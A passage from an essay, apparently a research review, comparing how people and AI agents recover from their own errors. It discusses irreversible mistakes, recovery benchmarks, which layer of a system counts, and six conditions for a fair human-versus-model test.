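Some errors, such as deleting the only copy of an experiment, can't be undone, and a high recovery rate doesn't make up for them. In the three-state model, these errors lead straight to failure, and only a lower *q* helps. But whether an error is reversible depends partly on how the surrounding system is built. Fox's colleagues added an undo layer around an ordinary mail server so that administrators could reverse mistakes that would otherwise have lost people's mail. It therefore makes sense to count irreversible errors separately and measure how many of the others are repaired in time.

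A system's recovery rate can also fall because the system has improved. Li found this in stronger models, which have fewer easy errors left to fix. In the three-state model, halving *q* to 0.015 and cutting *r* from 0.1 to 0.025 leaves survival at 0.44. The second agent looks four times worse by its repair rate, but it is equally likely to survive.

One remedy is to test recovery only on tasks that the system can do. In *UndoBench*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran every task twice from the same random starting point, once normally and once with a fault. In the main experiment's runs with a fault, an outside service did what the agent asked, such as renewing a subscription for $1,200, but the confirmation never arrived. An agent that simply tries again charges the customer twice. Two small Llama models completed 83.5% of the 2,880 normal runs. When they completed the normal run, they completed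 the matching run with a fault only 46.7% of the time.

Competence and recovery clearly diverge here, but they don't always. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compared the paths of two web agents with the path a person had taken through each task. The agent that returned to the person's path after more of its departures (36% against 31%) also completed more of its tasks (38% against 36%). If the two figures always moved together, measuring recovery would be unnecessary. Two agents are too few to show that, and leaving a person's path isn't always a mistake.

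Repair takes time too, and studies differ in how much they allow. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) gives agents that control robots until the end of the episode, and finds that they recovered from 57.7% of their failed actions. *GTAGym* (2026) gives agents that play a video game ten decisions after the first error, and counts a recovery only if they finish the task or make two successive moves that make progress. It counts unclear cases as failures and reports a recovery rate of 31.7% (179 of 565). These differences in rules could explain some of the gap between the two rates.

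The time limit can even determine whether agents or people score higher. Wang and colleagues cite RE-Bench, a benchmark that gives AI research tasks to agents and human experts. The agents scored four times as high as the experts with a two-hour limit, but the experts scored twice as high as the agents with a 32-hour limit. Wang and colleagues recommend dividing the total cost of all attempts, including failed ones, repairs and people's reviewing time, by the number of successes. The cost of a system that gets everything right on its fifth try then includes the four earlier attempts.

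### Whose recovery

Comparisons between people and models often give them different help, since laboratory volunteers know that the experimenter wants them to find errors, while an agent on an ordinary task usually has no such hint. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), Byeonghun Bang and colleagues tested agents that operate a computer and found that they rarely tried to return to an earlier state unprompted. When explicitly asked to, the general-purpose agents did much better, but models specially trained for computer use still struggled. The paper concludes that the ability is latent rather than absent.

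The unprompted figure should be used to predict what a system will do when nobody is watching, and the prompted figure to estimate what it could do with better instructions. Comparing prompted people with unprompted models, or the reverse, is a mistake.

The comparison also depends on what counts as part of the system. An airline crew recovers from errors that one pilot misses, and Axiom's agents produced a correct proof because Lean rejected their bad steps. In the experiment with lost confirmations, three of the outside services could recognise and ignore a repeated request if the agents labelled it. With labelled requests, the same models recovered every time on those three services. On payment renewals, for instance, success rose from 40% to 100% because the payment service could ignore the repeats.

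A footnote in Fox's paper, credited to Lisa Spainhower, explains why this confuses comparisons. Fast recovery inside one layer of a system looks like fewer failures from the layer above. In the million-step puzzle, for example, individual calls to the model sometimes gave a wrong move, but the vote discarded it, so the system's output contained no errors. Similarly, a person whose thumb starts towards the wrong key but stops in time makes no visible error.

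We can't choose between comparing recovery and comparing accuracy until we specify which layer we mean. The claim that people notice their mistakes and models don't has to be tested on one person and one model, without colleagues or checking programs. A decision about whether to hand over a job should be based on the whole system that will do it, including any colleagues and checking programs.

### Understanding or habit

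Good recovery may be evidence that a system understands what it is doing. Kaj Sotala's "oh" about the power cut seems to show understanding, because he could only have said it if he knew that video games need electricity. A model that writes "Wait" and fixes a sum may also understand its mistake, or it may have learned from its training that text often continues with a correction like this.

Silver and colleagues found some self-correction in every model they tested, including those whose makers had not advertised any training for it. They suggest that strong models already have the ability and that reinforcement learning amplifies it. Tsui made models correct far more errors by adding one word.

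A correction made out of habit still counts, because the best human corrections are habits too. People fix a wrong key press before they could have thought about it, sometimes without noticing. But people who understand subtraction will still defend the wrong answer of ten cents to the bat-and-ball problem. Their failure to correct the error doesn't show that they lack understanding, so the same failure doesn't show that a model does.

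The kinds of errors a system repairs are more informative than its recovery rate. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) examines this by planting errors that leave a model with different amounts of evidence of the mistake. Suppose a problem involves 12 bags at $2 each. If the planted text gives the price as $3, the model can check it against the question. If the text gives the total as $26, the model has to redo the sum. If the text then uses the $26 again in a later line, it seems to confirm the mistake. The paper predicts that recovery will be most common for the miscopied price and least common for the repeated total. A system that wrote "Wait" at regular intervals without detecting errors would not show this pattern.

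Even results in the expected order would show only that a model responds to evidence, and a critic such as Quattrociocchi could call that response another pattern. But no experiment on people shows more than that they respond to evidence.

### A fair test

A comparison of people and models that met the objections above would need six conditions.

1. People and models work on the same problems, with clear instructions and enough time for a good first attempt, and the experimenter records that attempt. Otherwise a rushed first answer will pass for recovery.
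2. The errors are the participants' own. Right answers go through the same review as wrong ones, nobody says which are which, and the experimenter reports the damage rate beside the recovery rate.
3. Everyone works at each of several levels of help: none, a notice that something may be wrong, the location of the error, and a tool or colleague who can check. Results from different levels are never compared with each other.
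4. Each task runs several times, with and without a fault from outside, so that the experimenter can separate tasks that someone can't do from failures to recover.
5. The experimenter inspects everything that the participant changed, not only the final result, and counts irreversible damage and unreported errors separately.
6. The time allowed for a repair is fixed in advance, at two or more lengths, and the results include the cost of every attempt.

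Some of the problems should come in pairs that differ only in a detail that shouldn't matter, like the size of the kiwis. These pairs would test whether recovery explains human robustness. If it does, then when people work without help, the irrelevant detail should hurt their first answers about as much as it hurts models' answers, and hurt their final answers much less.

The test would have to be large, mainly because good models make few errors. Estimating a recovery rate of about 30% to within five percentage points takes roughly 320 errors. Sixty people answering the eight trick questions that Meyer and colleagues used would make about that many, though it would be better to test a few more people because one person's errors tend to be alike. A model that got 97% of its questions right would have to answer nearly 11,000 questions to make as many errors.
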